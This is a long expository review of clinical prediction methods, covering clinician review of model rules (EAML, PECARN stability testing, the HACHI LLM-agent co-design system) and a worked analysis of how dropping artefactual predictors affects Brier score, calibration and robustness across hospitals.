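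The figure of 400 patients somewhat understates how much data the method needed, because the algorithm had already used about 17,000 patients to find the rules, and the researchers had used the outcomes in the original data to rank them. A hospital with only 400 patients could refit the coefficients of an existing set of rules but could not expect to discover an equally good set. The p-value comes from repeated subsamples of one hospital's data, so it doesn't measure how much the benefit would vary between hospitals.

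Performance on the recoded data and the later patients fell when the researchers dropped too many rules, keeping only the 53 with the closest agreement. Each rule only divides patients into those who match it and those who do not, so with fewer rules, patients whose risks differ are more likely to get the same prediction. Some of the dropped rules also contained real information that the clinicians had misjudged.

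Gennatas and colleagues suggest asking clinicians about all 2,000 original rules, which should produce more agreed rules to choose from. At the same pace this would take each clinician nearly 11 hours, although a group could share the work.

A developer can't use held-out patients from the same hospital to decide how many rules to drop, because the best score on them will usually come from ignoring the clinicians' judgements. Penalising rules instead of dropping them has the same problem, because with enough data cross-validation will set the penalty to zero. The developer needs a validation set in which the misleading patterns differ from those in the training data, ideally from another hospital, and then a third set to measure the chosen model's performance.

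### Predicting extubation in children

Digitale and colleagues came closer to testing EAML at a new site. They used 1,436 intubations at two children's intensive-care units, one a regional referral unit that treats very complex cases and the other at a community-based hospital and trauma centre. Every four hours, the model estimated the chance that a child would be successfully extubated 12 hours later. The researchers trained it on 80% of the intubations at the first unit and tested it on the remaining 20% and on those at the second unit.

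RuleFit selected 46 rules from 96. Twenty-five clinicians, including senior doctors, trainees, nurses and respiratory therapists, each took about 20 minutes to rate them. Their average ratings broadly matched the observed success rates, with an R-squared of 0.66.

| Model | AUC, first unit | AUC, second unit |
|---|---|---|
| All 46 rules | 0.817 | 0.791 |
| Soft EAML | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| 1 rule dropped | 0.814 | 0.797 |
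| 3 rules dropped | 0.814 | 0.799 |
| 5 rules dropped | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| 7 rules dropped | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| 11 rules dropped | 0.808 | 0.796 |

Dropping three rules raised the AUC at the second unit by 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.013) and lowered it at the first by an amount too small to distinguish from chance. Dropping seven or more rules significantly lowered the AUC at the first unit, and the gain at the second was no longer significant. As in Boston, dropping a few disputed rules worked better than dropping many.

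Digitale and colleagues say the gain is unlikely to matter clinically. They suggest it was small because the two groups of patients were not very different. Both units belong to one academic health system and use the same brand of record software, so many recording habits may have been the same. The clinicians who rated the rules worked at one or both units, so they may have used knowledge of the second unit that a developer would not have when sending a model to an unfamiliar hospital.

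Dropping the "12 hours on a ventilator" rule alone produced about four-fifths of the improvement at the second unit. No child covered by that rule was successfully extubated in the training data, but the researchers report success rates of 0.2 among the test patients at the first unit and 0.4 at the second. A rule that predicts no chance of success is likely to be wrong somewhere, and a developer might have found this one without clinicians by checking for subgroups with extreme outcomes.

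The results at the first unit are also less supportive than they may seem. The researchers split its data by date of intubation, so the test patients were presumably the later ones. They differed from the training patients, with infectious diseases the main diagnosis in 31% of their intubations, compared with 13% in the training data. EAML did not improve predictions for these patients, although it did for later patients in Boston.

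The study had no separate data for choosing how many rules to drop, so Digitale and colleagues report every version without selecting one. Of the seven EAML versions tested at the second unit, the one with three rules dropped has the highest AUC, 0.799. This is probably slightly higher than a developer would achieve by choosing in advance how many rules to drop.

Neither study shows whether the predicted risks stayed accurate. Gennatas and colleagues report no calibration results in their paper or its supplement, and Digitale and colleagues report none in their main paper. This is a serious gap because dropping or shrinking rules changes the predicted risk of every patient who matched them. A developer who removes rules may have to recalibrate the model.

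### Rules for a vital-signs alarm

A more recent system gives clinicians a larger role. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built an alarm that warns of dangerously low blood pressure or blood oxygen within the next three hours. It uses heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood oxygen, which bedside monitors recorded every second. They trained it on data from an intensive-care unit in Guangzhou, China, and tested it externally on the Boston hospital's records.

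The researchers extracted 3,198 rules from a random forest and cut them to 389 with sparse regression. Three clinicians then scored each rule from 1 (poor fit with clinical knowledge) to 3 (strong fit). The researchers removed a rule only if its average score was 1 and its accuracy was in the lowest third, which left 180 rules. A panel of 15 clinicians examined the cases in which each rule had raised an alarm and changed the rule's conditions by majority vote. An automatic search then chose new thresholds for the revised conditions.

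EAML penalises a rule when the clinicians and the data disagree, whereas the first stage of Wang and colleagues' method removes a rule when both count against it. A misleading rule that fits the training data well would survive that stage even if all three clinicians thought it implausible, and only the later panel could correct it. The stated criterion can't account for all 209 removed rules, since a third of 389 is only about 130. The researchers also excluded rules with contradictory trends in the same vital sign, but the main paper does not give the number of these rules.

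They measured performance by F1, as Bhasker and colleagues did. At the Chinese hospital, F1 was 0.48 for the random forest, 0.52 for the 389 rules and 0.56 after the clinicians' changes. In Boston, the final system scored 0.53, compared with 0.46 for the random forest at its default threshold and 0.48 at a threshold chosen to maximise F1.

The Boston comparison is encouraging because the hospital is in another country and has very different patients. But Wang and colleagues do not report how the 389 rules performed in Boston before the clinicians changed them, so the improvement could have come from the sparse regression or the new thresholds. The only comparison that starts from the 389 rules used patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, and it also combines the effects of the clinicians' judgement and the automatic search.

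In Boston the final system had a higher F1 than the random forest with the F1 threshold, but it detected fewer events (1,045 of 2,529, compared with 1,109) and gave a shorter median warning (20 minutes, compared with 40). The F1 scores imply that about three-quarters of the final system's alarms were correct, compared with about half of the forest's. Nurses might reasonably prefer fewer false alarms, but a doctor who needs time to prepare treatment might prefer the forest. Calibration doesn't apply to the final system, because it produces a yes-or-no alarm rather than a predicted risk.

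### When the clinicians are wrong

A large rank difference shows only that the clinicians and the data disagree. In Boston, Gennatas and colleagues attribute six of the 12 largest disagreements to misjudgement by the clinicians and only three to the two data faults. They give no specific cause for the other three, which involve rules that combine reduced coma scores with a fairly low heart rate, but the miscoded coma scores may have contributed.

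Four of the six misjudged rules involved high levels of urea or bilirubin in the blood. Both are known to be associated with death in seriously ill patients, but the clinicians underrated the risk. Two of these four rules covered patients with moderate or good coma scores, which may have reassured the clinicians. Penalising these rules makes the model worse, and the penalty would be larger if the clinicians agreed with each other.

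The other two rules covered patients in their mid-seventies and older who were otherwise in fairly good condition. The clinicians ranked these patients' risk 44 and 48 places higher than it ranked in the data. Gennatas and colleagues conclude that doctors overestimate the danger of old age by itself, and suggest investigating whether this affects treatment.

The apparent mistake about age could be another effect of the missing data. The median oxygen ratio in both subgroups was 332.6, exactly the value the researchers had used to fill gaps, so many of these patients had probably never had the measurement. Nearly all unmeasured patients were breathing without a tube. Doctors may have left them untested because they looked well, in which case their low death rate would partly reflect that judgement. The clinicians who rated the rules saw only an ordinary-looking ratio and had no way of knowing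 that the measurement might be missing.

The way a survey presents a rule can also mislead clinicians. Digitale and colleagues think that clinicians may have misread "12 hours intubated" as describing a child whom doctors already considered ready for extubation, and who would therefore have a good chance of success. The phrase meant only that the child had been on the ventilator for 12 hours when the model made its prediction. The study's design may have added to the confusion, because it included only intubations that lasted more than 24 hours. Very few children could therefore have been extubated 12 hours after a prediction made at hour 12, and a clinician who overlooked this would expect a much higher success rate.

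The clinicians may have made the opposite mistake about children who had been on a ventilator for weeks. They ranked two of these subgroups 15 and 18 places lower than the subgroups ranked in the data, perhaps because they gave too much weight to how long the children had been ventilated. Most children eventually come off the ventilator, and a long time on it does not always mean that extubation is more likely to fail.

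Surveying more clinicians reduces random errors but not the errors they share. Digitale and colleagues found similar results when they used only senior doctors' ratings, and eight of the 11 most disputed rules were the same. This makes it less likely that inexperienced raters explain the findings, but senior doctors can share a misconception with the people they trained.

Shared habits are a particular concern in the extubation study. Its outcome combined failed extubations with cases in which nobody had tried, so the model mostly predicted when doctors would decide to remove the tube. The raters worked in the units where doctors made those decisions. If staff kept children on ventilators longer than necessary for some local reason, a rule reflecting that habit could match both the data and the raters' judgement, and EAML would keep it.

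The same limitation applies to any artefact that clinicians find plausible, such as the link between a blood test at an unusual hour and a higher risk of death. A rule based on that link would have a small rank difference and get little or no penalty. To find such a rule, someone would have to ask the clinicians why the subgroup is at higher risk, as well as whether it is.

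## Clinicians reviewing and revising whole models

Some teams show clinicians a whole candidate model, collect their objections and rebuild it. Clinicians who only rate rules one at a time don't see how the rules work together, and they can't object to the choice of patients or ask for a different model. Reviewing the whole model allows larger corrections, such as removing patients who should never have been in the data, but it makes it harder to tell how much of any improvement came from the clinicians.

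### Keeping what survives a change of method

Developers make many debatable choices, such as how to fill in missing values, where to put cut-offs and which algorithm to use. A predictor that matters under only one set of choices may not matter in another hospital. Under the Predictability-Computability-Stability framework, a model must do well on held-out patients (predictability), other people must be able to feasibly rerun the analysis (computability), and the conclusions must hold when developers switch to other reasonable choices (stability). Clinicians and data scientists decide together which alternatives count as reasonable.

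In *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2022) applied the framework to a rule for children who have had a blow to the torso. A CT scan can find internal injuries, but its radiation slightly raises the risk of cancer. The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN) therefore developed the rule, which classes a child as at very low risk of an abdominal injury that needs treatment, such as surgery or a blood transfusion, if none of seven signs is present. The signs are injury to the abdominal wall (including seat-belt marks), a coma score below 14, abdominal tenderness, abdominal pain, vomiting, injury to the chest wall and reduced breath sounds.

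The PECARN data cover 12,044 children from 20 emergency departments, 203 of whom had such an injury. Kornblith and colleagues trained several other readable models on 7,985 of the children, including decision trees, rule lists and RuleFit, the method that EAML builds on. They tested these models on the other 4,059 and looked for predictors that recurred in the models that did well. They also shuffled each predictor's values among the children, which increases a model's errors if the predictor matters. Abdominal wall injury, a low coma score and abdominal tenderness were stable on both checks.

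The team mostly varied the type of model. They also tried different ways of coding the coma score, which made little difference, but they did not apply the framework to data cleaning. An artefact in the data could therefore have affected every model they compared. This risk was lower than with routine records, because staff recorded the signs on a standard form and the team used only signs on which examiners agreed at least moderately well.

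The external test used 2,188 children from 14 trauma centres outside the network.

| Rule | Injuries found, PECARN data | Injuries found, other centres |
|---|---|---|
| All seven signs | 197 of 203 | 60 of 62 |
| Three stable signs | 186 of 203 | 60 of 62 |

At the other centres, the three stable signs identified every injury that the full rule did, but the other four signs may still be useful. In the PECARN data, the three signs missed 17 injured children, and the other four identified 11 of them. At the other centres, the three signs missed only two children, so the other four could have identified at most two more. If the other four usually identify 11 in 17 of the children the three signs miss, they would miss both children about one time in eight. Kornblith and colleagues themselves consider the shorter rule's sensitivity in the PECARN data unacceptably low.

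A shorter rule should lead to fewer unnecessary scans, since any one sign is enough to flag a child. Kornblith and colleagues report that the four extra signs substantially lower specificity in the PECARN data, but report the same specificity, 44%, for both rules at the other centres. Equal specificity would mean the extra signs flagged no additional uninjured children there, which is hard to believe.

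They also conclude that the framework correctly ranked the models before external validation. It identified the worst one, a type of random forest whose sensitivity fell from 98% on its training data to 71% on held-out children and was 81% at the other centres. But it would also have rejected a decision tree because its sensitivity was only 84% on held-out children, and at the other centres the tree reached 94%, with a specificity of 60%. With only 70 injured children in the held-out data and 62 at the other centres, a few children can change the rankings. The random forest's problem also looks like overfitting, which any test on held-out patients can reveal.

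### Later tests of the abdominal rule

Kornblith and colleagues recommended testing the original rule on new patients as they arrived. Holmes, Yen and colleagues (2024) tested it on 7,542 children at six US emergency departments in *PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*. Clinicians recorded the signs before seeing any scan results. The rule flagged all 145 children whose injuries needed treatment (95% confidence interval for sensitivity 98% to 100%). None of the 3,488 children it classed as very low risk had an injury that needed treatment.

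The seven-sign rule flagged about 3,900 uninjured children and left 3,488 unflagged, so its specificity was about 47%. NICHD's *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth*, a summary from the US institute that funded the study, mistakenly treats those 3,488 as all the uninjured children. The result is strong evidence for the seven-sign rule but provides no support for using only three signs, which the study did not test.

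The rule looked far more selective in Hong Kong. *Validation of PECARN as a clinical decision rule for CT imaging* (Tsang, Fung and colleagues, 2026) applied it to old records from one trauma centre. The rule identified all 13 serious injuries, but with so few cases the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 61% to 100%. The reported specificity was 97%, or about 94% after adding the flagged children who had no abdominal scan. Tsang and colleagues think doctors often did not record mild signs they considered unimportant, so the rule counted those signs as absent. A doctor using the rule at the bedside would notice these signs and flag more children.

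### An AI agent that proposes predictors

Kornblith and Singh later worked on a system that gives clinicians several chances to object. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, call it HACHI. It builds a small logistic regression from yes-no questions about a patient's notes, which they call concepts. In each round, an AI agent based on a large language model does the following:

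1. It reads every note and lists short phrases that describe the patient.
2. It fits a regression to find the phrases most associated with the outcome, after accounting for the concepts already in the model.
3. It uses those phrases and general medical knowledge to propose new concepts, such as whether the note mentions loss of consciousness, and answers each question for every patient.
4. It tries each new concept in place of an existing one and keeps the best replacement if the AUC on validation data rises.

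After several passes through these steps, the clinicians and data scientists spend one to two hours reviewing the model, the answers for individual patients, and the wrong predictions. They can then rewrite the agent's instructions, change which patients are in the data, or alter how the program selects concepts. The finished model doesn't need a language model, because a clinician can answer the questions directly.

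### Four rounds on head injury

The model in the first study was meant to predict which children with a head injury would be diagnosed with a traumatic brain injury. The study began with 400 children who had the diagnosis and 400 who did not, from the Oakland and San Francisco (Mission Bay) emergency departments of the same children's hospital. A team of one paediatric emergency doctor, one clinical data analyst and three data scientists limited the model to five concepts.

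The first model had an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One of its concepts was whether the note mentioned a coma score at all, which depends on how staff write notes. Another was a brain bleed, which doctors usually find only with a CT scan. The researchers had excluded nursing and triage notes written after the scan, but many children had arrived from other hospitals where a scan had already shown the injury. The model was therefore partly predicting a diagnosis that was already in the notes.

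For the second round, the team removed children with earlier scan results, which left 304 cases. They also required every question to be about whether the note mentioned *the patient having* something. The AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.90, but the two figures come from different sets of patients, so the drop doesn't measure how much the leak had inflated the score.

The new model predicted a higher risk for children aged two or over with a normal coma score, the opposite of what clinicians expect. So the data scientists added a check that let the program select a concept only if its coefficient had the expected sign, which the language model supplied. The AUC stayed at 0.90. Vallon and colleagues' constraints on direction also left performance unchanged.

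A sign check removes a suspicious concept without explaining it. One possible explanation is that staff recorded coma scores more often when they were worried about a child. The reworded questions would not have prevented this, because "no" can mean either that the score was abnormal or that nobody wrote it down. The final model has a similar weakness, since one of its concepts is whether the note mentions a normal gait.

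Before the last round, the team compared the two sites. The third model had an AUC of 0.93 at Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland supplied three-quarters of the patients. Loss of consciousness, the model's strongest predictor, separated injured from uninjured children well there but not at Mission Bay. The team thought this difference was clinically plausible, because Oakland is a trauma referral centre that sees more severe cases.

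In the fourth round, they gave the two sites equal total weight, so each Mission Bay patient counted about three times as much as an Oakland patient. The AUC rose to 0.80 at Mission Bay and stayed at 0.93 at Oakland. The coefficient for loss of consciousness fell from 4.34 to 1.58, so it multiplied the odds of a brain injury by about 5 instead of 77. The remaining concepts were altered mental status, headache, head trauma and normal gait.

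The improvement at Mission Bay is large, but both sites were in the training data, so it doesn't show that the model would work at a third hospital. The team also used results on held-out patients after each round to decide what to change. By the fourth round those patients were no longer a fully independent test, so 0.80 may be slightly too high. Some of the remaining gap could reflect differences in case mix that no model could remove.

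### Comparison with the existing head-injury rule

Feng and colleagues compared the final model, which had an overall AUC of 0.91, with two alternatives. The PECARN head-injury rule had an AUC of 0.75 when a program extracted its signs from the same notes. A model based on a one-off list of predictors reached 0.88. They took that list from the candidates for a PECARN rule and from suggestions by OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors.

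The PECARN result probably reflects the notes more than the rule. When clinicians examined children directly in the 2024 study, the head-injury rules flagged all 42 children under two with important brain injuries and 168 of the 170 older ones. The rules are designed to miss almost no clinically important injuries, whereas HACHI's outcome was any diagnosis of traumatic brain injury.

HACHI's advantage over the one-off list is also uncertain. With thresholds set to find about 90% of cases, its final model had a specificity of 81% (95% confidence interval 55% to 88%), compared with 64% (0% to 88%) for the list. The predicted risks cannot be used as they stand, because nearly half the children in the dataset had a brain injury, whereas about 1% of children with head trauma in the 2024 study had a clinically important one.

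### Kidney injury after surgery

The second study used anaesthetists' preoperative notes to predict kidney injury in the week after general surgery. The team consisted of an anaesthetist, a clinical data analyst and two data scientists. They used data from 800 patients who developed kidney injury and 800 who did not, all of whom had surgery between January 2016 and March 2024. They limited the model to ten concepts.

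The first model considered only the patient's characteristics, such as diabetes and signs of infection. The clinical team pointed out that the type of surgery often matters more, so for the second round they told the agent to consider it. They also asked for more specific concepts, and the anaesthetist suggested some, such as how long the surgery would take and whether the patient was coming from intensive care. For the third round, they required precise definitions. For example, "high-risk surgery" was defined as major surgery, such as a large abdominal operation, or an expected blood loss above 500 mL.

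After these rounds, the researchers collected a second test set from April to December 2024:

| Model | AUC, 2016 to March 2024 | AUC, April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| One-off list of 30 predictors | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Kheterpal score (an existing model) | 0.64 to 0.66 | 0.67 |

This is better evidence than the head-injury study, because the team apparently did not use the later patients to revise the model. The improvement from the first round to the second held up in these patients, but the improvement from the second to the third did not. The final model still did clearly better than the one-off list. Feng and colleagues suggest that precise definitions improved the model by making the answers more consistent, but the results in the later patients do not support this. Precise definitions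 may still be worthwhile if they help two clinicians answer the same question in the same way.

The later patients came from the same hospital within nine months of the original data, so record-keeping had little time to change. Feng and colleagues also note that all the testing was retrospective and that a different team might have ended up with different concepts.

### What the clinicians contributed

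Feng and colleagues argue that a fully automated process would have missed the leak, the note-writing artefact and the gap between sites. The study can't establish this, because it had no control arm in which the agent went through the same number of rounds without experts. The closest comparisons are the first round and the one-off list, neither of which was revised. A fairer control would use a second language model to criticise each candidate and rewrite the instructions. Giving the agent more passes within a round brought no significant improvement, so extra computing time alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

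The brain-bleed leak is the strongest evidence for clinical review. The agent exposed the problem by selecting the concept, but recognising it required knowing when doctors learn of a bleed. Filtering notes by time had not prevented the leak. Other corrections depended less on clinical knowledge. Any developer could have compared the two sites and given them equal weight, although the clinicians' explanation made it more plausible that the gap was real. For the sign check, the concern came from clinical intuition, the data scientists devised the remedy and the language model assessed the direction of each effect.

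The largest gain followed the clinicians' advice about surgery, but it came partly from correcting a restriction in the agent's original instructions, which had asked only about patient characteristics. The Kheterpal score already included surgery type, so a developer who had read about that score could have avoided the restriction. The anaesthetist also suspected that patients' regular medications would help prediction. The agent considered them in the third round, but the final model has no separate concept for any medication.

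### Comparisons with automatic selection

A test of clinical review should compare the model before and after review on patients who differ from the training patients. The intensive-care readmission study by Hegselmann and colleagues comes close to this, because it tested the models on patients from the most recent years. Two physicians and the developer spent four hours inspecting 80 single-feature curves and five terms for pairs of features, and removed 18 of the 85. They found that the hospital had measured blood-clotting time differently since 2019, and removed five curves that depended on the old method.

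Clinicians should be well placed to notice this kind of shift, but removing the 13 curves left the AUC at about 0.68. Hegselmann and colleagues nevertheless report that inspection improved performance, comparing the inspected model with the version that included the pair terms, which had an AUC of 0.646. Adding those terms had lowered the AUC, so removing them only restored it.

The physicians' comments suggest why reviewing a whole model is difficult. They tended to invent explanations for curves without clear evidence, and they trusted the algorithm more when a curve was hard to interpret. Most curves had at least one questionable feature, so the decision to remove one was often arbitrary. Hegselmann and colleagues expect reviewers to disagree often about what to remove. In the study by Vallon and colleagues, clinicians showed no overall preference for the model that followed clinical knowledge.

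Pulavarthy, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Human-Guided Agentic AI for Multimodal Clinical Prediction*, based on their entry in a competition with three hospital prediction tasks. They estimate that human decisions raised F1 by a total of 0.065 over an AI agent working alone. On the readmission task, F1 in cross-validation rose from 0.846 to 0.896 after people told the agent to combine more tables, use longer phrases from discharge notes and average several kinds of model. Most of this guidance drew on data-science expertise, and the paper describes the people as analysts. The test data also came from the same benchmark as the training data, so the gain is not evidence of robustness.

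Two studies have a similar limitation. *Scaling Clinician-Grade Feature Generation from Clinical Notes with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) uses cross-validation to evaluate predictors that clinicians defined, including versions that a language model extracted by following their instructions. *Evaluation of the impact of expert knowledge* (2025) examines whether expert-designed scores improve automatically generated predictors, but all its experiments come from a single project.

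Developers often combine automatic and manual selection of predictors without measuring the effect of each. *Pre-AF 13* (2026) is a risk score for an irregular heartbeat. Automatic methods cut its 73 candidate predictors to 21, and manual inspection then cut these to 13. Testing both versions on patients from elsewhere would show whether the manual inspection made the score more robust.

*A Two-Stage Prediction Strategy for Primary Hyperparathyroidism* (2026) shows how developers could test clinicians' choice of predictors against an automatic choice. The researchers chose predictors on clinical grounds, fixed the coefficients and applied the models unchanged to patients at two other sites. Afterwards they also examined every combination of up to four candidate predictors. If developers also fixed the best automatically chosen combination in advance, they could compare it with the clinicians'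 choice on the same new patients.

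## What robustness costs in calibration on the original population

Removing a misleading predictor usually makes a model score worse on held-out patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. Part of this loss is unavoidable because the predictor carried information there. Developers can usually recover the rest, which depends on how they remove the predictor. The AUC can't separate these two losses because it ignores calibration, so measuring them requires a score that also reflects whether the predicted risks are right.

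### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. If p_i is patient i's predicted risk and y_i is 1 for patients who have the outcome and 0 for the others,

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% adds 0.04 to the sum if she stays well and 0.64 if she has the outcome. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) explains that the expected score is lowest when every prediction equals the patient's true risk. A developer therefore can't expect to improve the score by overstating or understating risks.

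To split the score, group patients who have the same predicted risk. Let p_k be the predicted risk in group k, q_k the proportion of the group who have the outcome, and w_k the group's share of all patients. The average squared error within the group is

q_k(1 − p_k)² + (1 − q_k)p_k² = (p_k − q_k)² + q_k(1 − q_k)

The first term on the right is zero when the predicted risk is correct. The second is the uncertainty that remains even then. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) averages this over the groups and rearranges it. With ȳ as the overall proportion of patients who have the outcome, the result is

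Brier score = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

or, in words,

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome variance

The Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution plus outcome variance. Resolution measures how far the model separates patients into groups whose observed risks differ, and outcome variance depends only on how common the outcome is. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this decomposition to Murphy in 1973 and notes that a model that gives everybody the same prediction has zero resolution. If that prediction is the average risk, its Brier score equals the outcome variance, so another model can do better only if its resolution exceeds its calibration error. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the same decomposition without grouping, so it applies to models whose predictions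 can take any value.

The resolution term contains observed risks but no predicted ones, so changing every 30% prediction to 40% can't change resolution unless it merges two groups of patients. The change can still improve or worsen calibration.

Brier scores from different populations are hard to compare, and a low score is not evidence of good calibration. In one of Hoessly's simulations, perfect predictions had a median score of 0.168. In another, where most patients' true risks were closer to 0 or 1, predictions that were all 10 percentage points too high scored 0.064.

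### Dropping an artefact, with and without refitting

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients, 310 of whom deteriorated. The records show whether each patient was severely ill on arrival and whether a doctor ordered a blood test overnight. The test order is an artefact because it reflects when doctors at this hospital choose to test.

| Patients | Number | Deteriorated | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
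| Severe, tested overnight | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Severe, not tested | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Mild, tested overnight | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Mild, not tested | 400 | 40 | 10% |

A full model that uses both facts predicts exactly these risks. A developer who distrusts the test order could refit the model using severity alone. The new model predicts 48% for severe patients (240 of 500) and 14% for mild ones (70 of 500).

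The developer could also adjust the full model's predictions without refitting it. Treating every patient as untested gives predictions of 30% for severe patients and 10% for mild ones. A smaller adjustment halves the effect of the test order on the log-odds, which lowers the predictions for tested patients to about 45% if they are severe and 18% if they are mild.

The outcome variance is 0.31 × 0.69, or 0.214, for all four models:

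| Model | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 0.043 | 0.171 |
| Severity only, refitted | 0 | 0.029 | 0.185 |
| Test effect halved, not refitted | 0.009 | 0.043 | 0.180 |
| Test ignored, not refitted | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.202 |

Refitting the model on severity alone reduces only its resolution. Ignoring the test without refitting reduces resolution by the same amount and adds a calibration error, because the model then predicts an average risk of 20% when 31% of patients deteriorate. The calibration error more than doubles the total loss in performance, from 0.014 to 0.031.

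Halving the effect does not reduce resolution, because the model still separates the same groups, but its average prediction falls to 25%. Its Brier score is better than the severity-only model's, even though its predicted risks are wrong for every tested patient.

Deleting a curve from a finished additive model is similar to ignoring the test without refitting. It distorts the average prediction less if the developer has centred the curve so that its average contribution to the log-odds is zero. The hard version of EAML refits the model after dropping rules, so it should mainly lose resolution. The soft version also refits, but its penalty can leave the predicted differences between patients too small.

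The severity-only model is calibrated overall but not within every group of patients at the original hospital. It gives all severe patients a risk of 48%, but 60% of those tested overnight deteriorate, compared with 30% of the others. It predicts an average risk of 40% for all 400 tested patients, of whom 53% deteriorate, and 25% for the 600 untested patients, of whom 17% deteriorate. These errors cancel out, so they don't show up in the overall calibration curve.

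These errors could matter for care, because the severity-only model underestimates risk in patients doctors are already worried about. A doctor who knows about the test order can allow for this, but an automatic alert based on the model would use the estimate uncorrected.

### The same models at another hospital

Suppose a second hospital routinely tests every patient overnight, so a test order no longer shows which patients worried a doctor. As at the first hospital, half the patients are severe, and 48% of severe patients and 14% of mild ones deteriorate. The full model treats everyone as a tested patient and predicts a risk of 60% for severe patients and 30% for mild ones. Its predictions average 45%, but only 31% of patients deteriorate. Its Brier score rises to 0.205, while the severity-only model's stays at 0.185. These scores can be compared between the hospitals because the outcome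 is equally common at both.

The full model is better by 0.014 at the original hospital and worse by 0.020 at the new one. If the models were used only at hospitals like these two, the severity-only model would have the better average score whenever more than 41% of patients were at hospitals like the new one. Real hospitals will differ in more complicated ways, but the example shows that the value of robustness depends on where the model will be used.

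AUC alone is a misleading basis for choosing between the two models. At the original hospital, the AUC is 0.76 for the full model and 0.70 for the severity-only model. At the new hospital it is 0.70 for both, because the full model still ranks severe patients above mild ones. A developer who looked only at AUCs would conclude that the severity-only model performs worse at the original hospital and offers no benefit at the new one.

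The effect of dropping the artefact on treatment depends on the risk threshold at which doctors treat. At a threshold of 25%, the full model's net benefit at the original hospital is 0.160, against 0.153 for the severity-only model. At the new hospital, the full model leads doctors to treat everyone and its net benefit falls to 0.080, while the severity-only model's stays at 0.153. At a threshold of 40%, dropping the artefact reduces net benefit at the original hospital from 0.100 to 0.067 and does not change it at the new hospital, where both models lead doctors to treat only severe patients.

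### Samples and weights that change the baseline risk

Developers can also disturb calibration by how they select patients for training. In case-control sampling, they include every patient with the outcome but only some of the others, which saves work when the outcome is rare. If they keep a fraction r of the patients without the outcome, every patient's odds of the outcome are 1/r times as high in the sample as in the population. In a logistic model this changes only the constant, so adding log r (a negative number) to the constant corrects the predictions.

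For their head-injury model, Feng and colleagues began with equal numbers of children with and without a brain injury. When a model is trained on a sample like that, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a true risk equal to the outcome's prevalence in the population. If the prevalence is 2%, a prediction of 50% should be corrected to 2%. If a study reports only AUCs, readers cannot tell that the predictions need this correction.

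Some developers account for case-control sampling when they evaluate a model. *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026), which used case-control data on surgical patients, recomputes calibration at prevalences of 10%, 20% and 40%. It also weights patients to undo the effect of the sampling when calculating net benefit.

Giving hospitals equal weight, as Feng and colleagues did with their two sites, can shift the baseline too. Suppose 750 patients at one hospital and 250 at another have identical records, and 40% of the first group and 16% of the second have the outcome. Ordinary training gives them all a risk of 34%, the average over the 1,000 patients. Equal weighting gives 28%, the average of the two hospitals' rates. A risk of 28% is too low for the original population as a whole, although it is closer than 34% to the smaller hospital's rate.

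If the recorded characteristics had fully explained why the hospitals' rates differed, patients with identical records would have had the same risk at both hospitals, and the weights would have made little difference. The shift in baseline risk is therefore largest when something important is missing from the records. The correction for case-control sampling doesn't apply here, because no single fraction r describes the weights' effect.

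### Calibration at every training site

All this might suggest a general trade-off between robustness and calibration. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, give a reason to doubt it. They studied models that are calibrated separately at every training site, which requires

P(Y = 1 | predicted risk = α, site = e) = α

for every site e and every predicted risk α that occurs there. They compare this with invariance, which requires only that the probability on the left is the same at every site, whatever its value.

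A model that is calibrated at every training site is also invariant across those sites, because patients with a predicted risk of α have the outcome with probability α at all of them. Wald and colleagues also prove a converse, that a single adjustment to an invariant model's predicted risks will make it calibrated at every training site without increasing its average squared error at any of them.

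In the worked example, a full-model prediction of 60% corresponds to an observed risk of 60% at the first hospital and 48% at the second. The severity-only model predicts either 48% or 14%, and each prediction matches the observed risk at both hospitals. A developer who had data from both hospitals and required calibration at each would therefore reject the full model and could accept the severity-only one. The severity-only model has lower resolution at the first hospital, but its overall calibration there is no worse.

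This doesn't remove the problem with tested patients. The definition groups patients by predicted risk, so a model can satisfy it at every site and still misestimate risk for a subgroup that its predictors don't identify.

Good calibration at the training sites doesn't guarantee good calibration at a new one without stronger assumptions, under which Wald and colleagues prove several results. In one theorem, the outcome causes every feature, the features follow normal distributions, and some of them have a different relation to the outcome at each site. If a linear model is calibrated at more than 2d sufficiently varied sites, where d is the number of these unstable features, it must give all of them a coefficient of zero. With 20 unstable features, this requires at least 41 hospitals. A second theorem covers regression models that also use causes of the outcome, and shows that a model calibrated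 at enough sites must give those causes their correct coefficients. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) derives a related result in a setting with only two sites, so the number of sites needed depends on the assumptions.

Hospital data often violate these assumptions. Wald and colleagues assume that there are no hidden variables and the site has no direct effect on the outcome, which rules out unrecorded differences in treatment or smoking. In their first theorem, they also assume that prevalence is the same at every site. When prevalence differs, even a diagnostic model that uses valid symptoms will be miscalibrated at one or more sites. A developer who required calibration at every hospital might then reject a useful symptom along with the artefacts.

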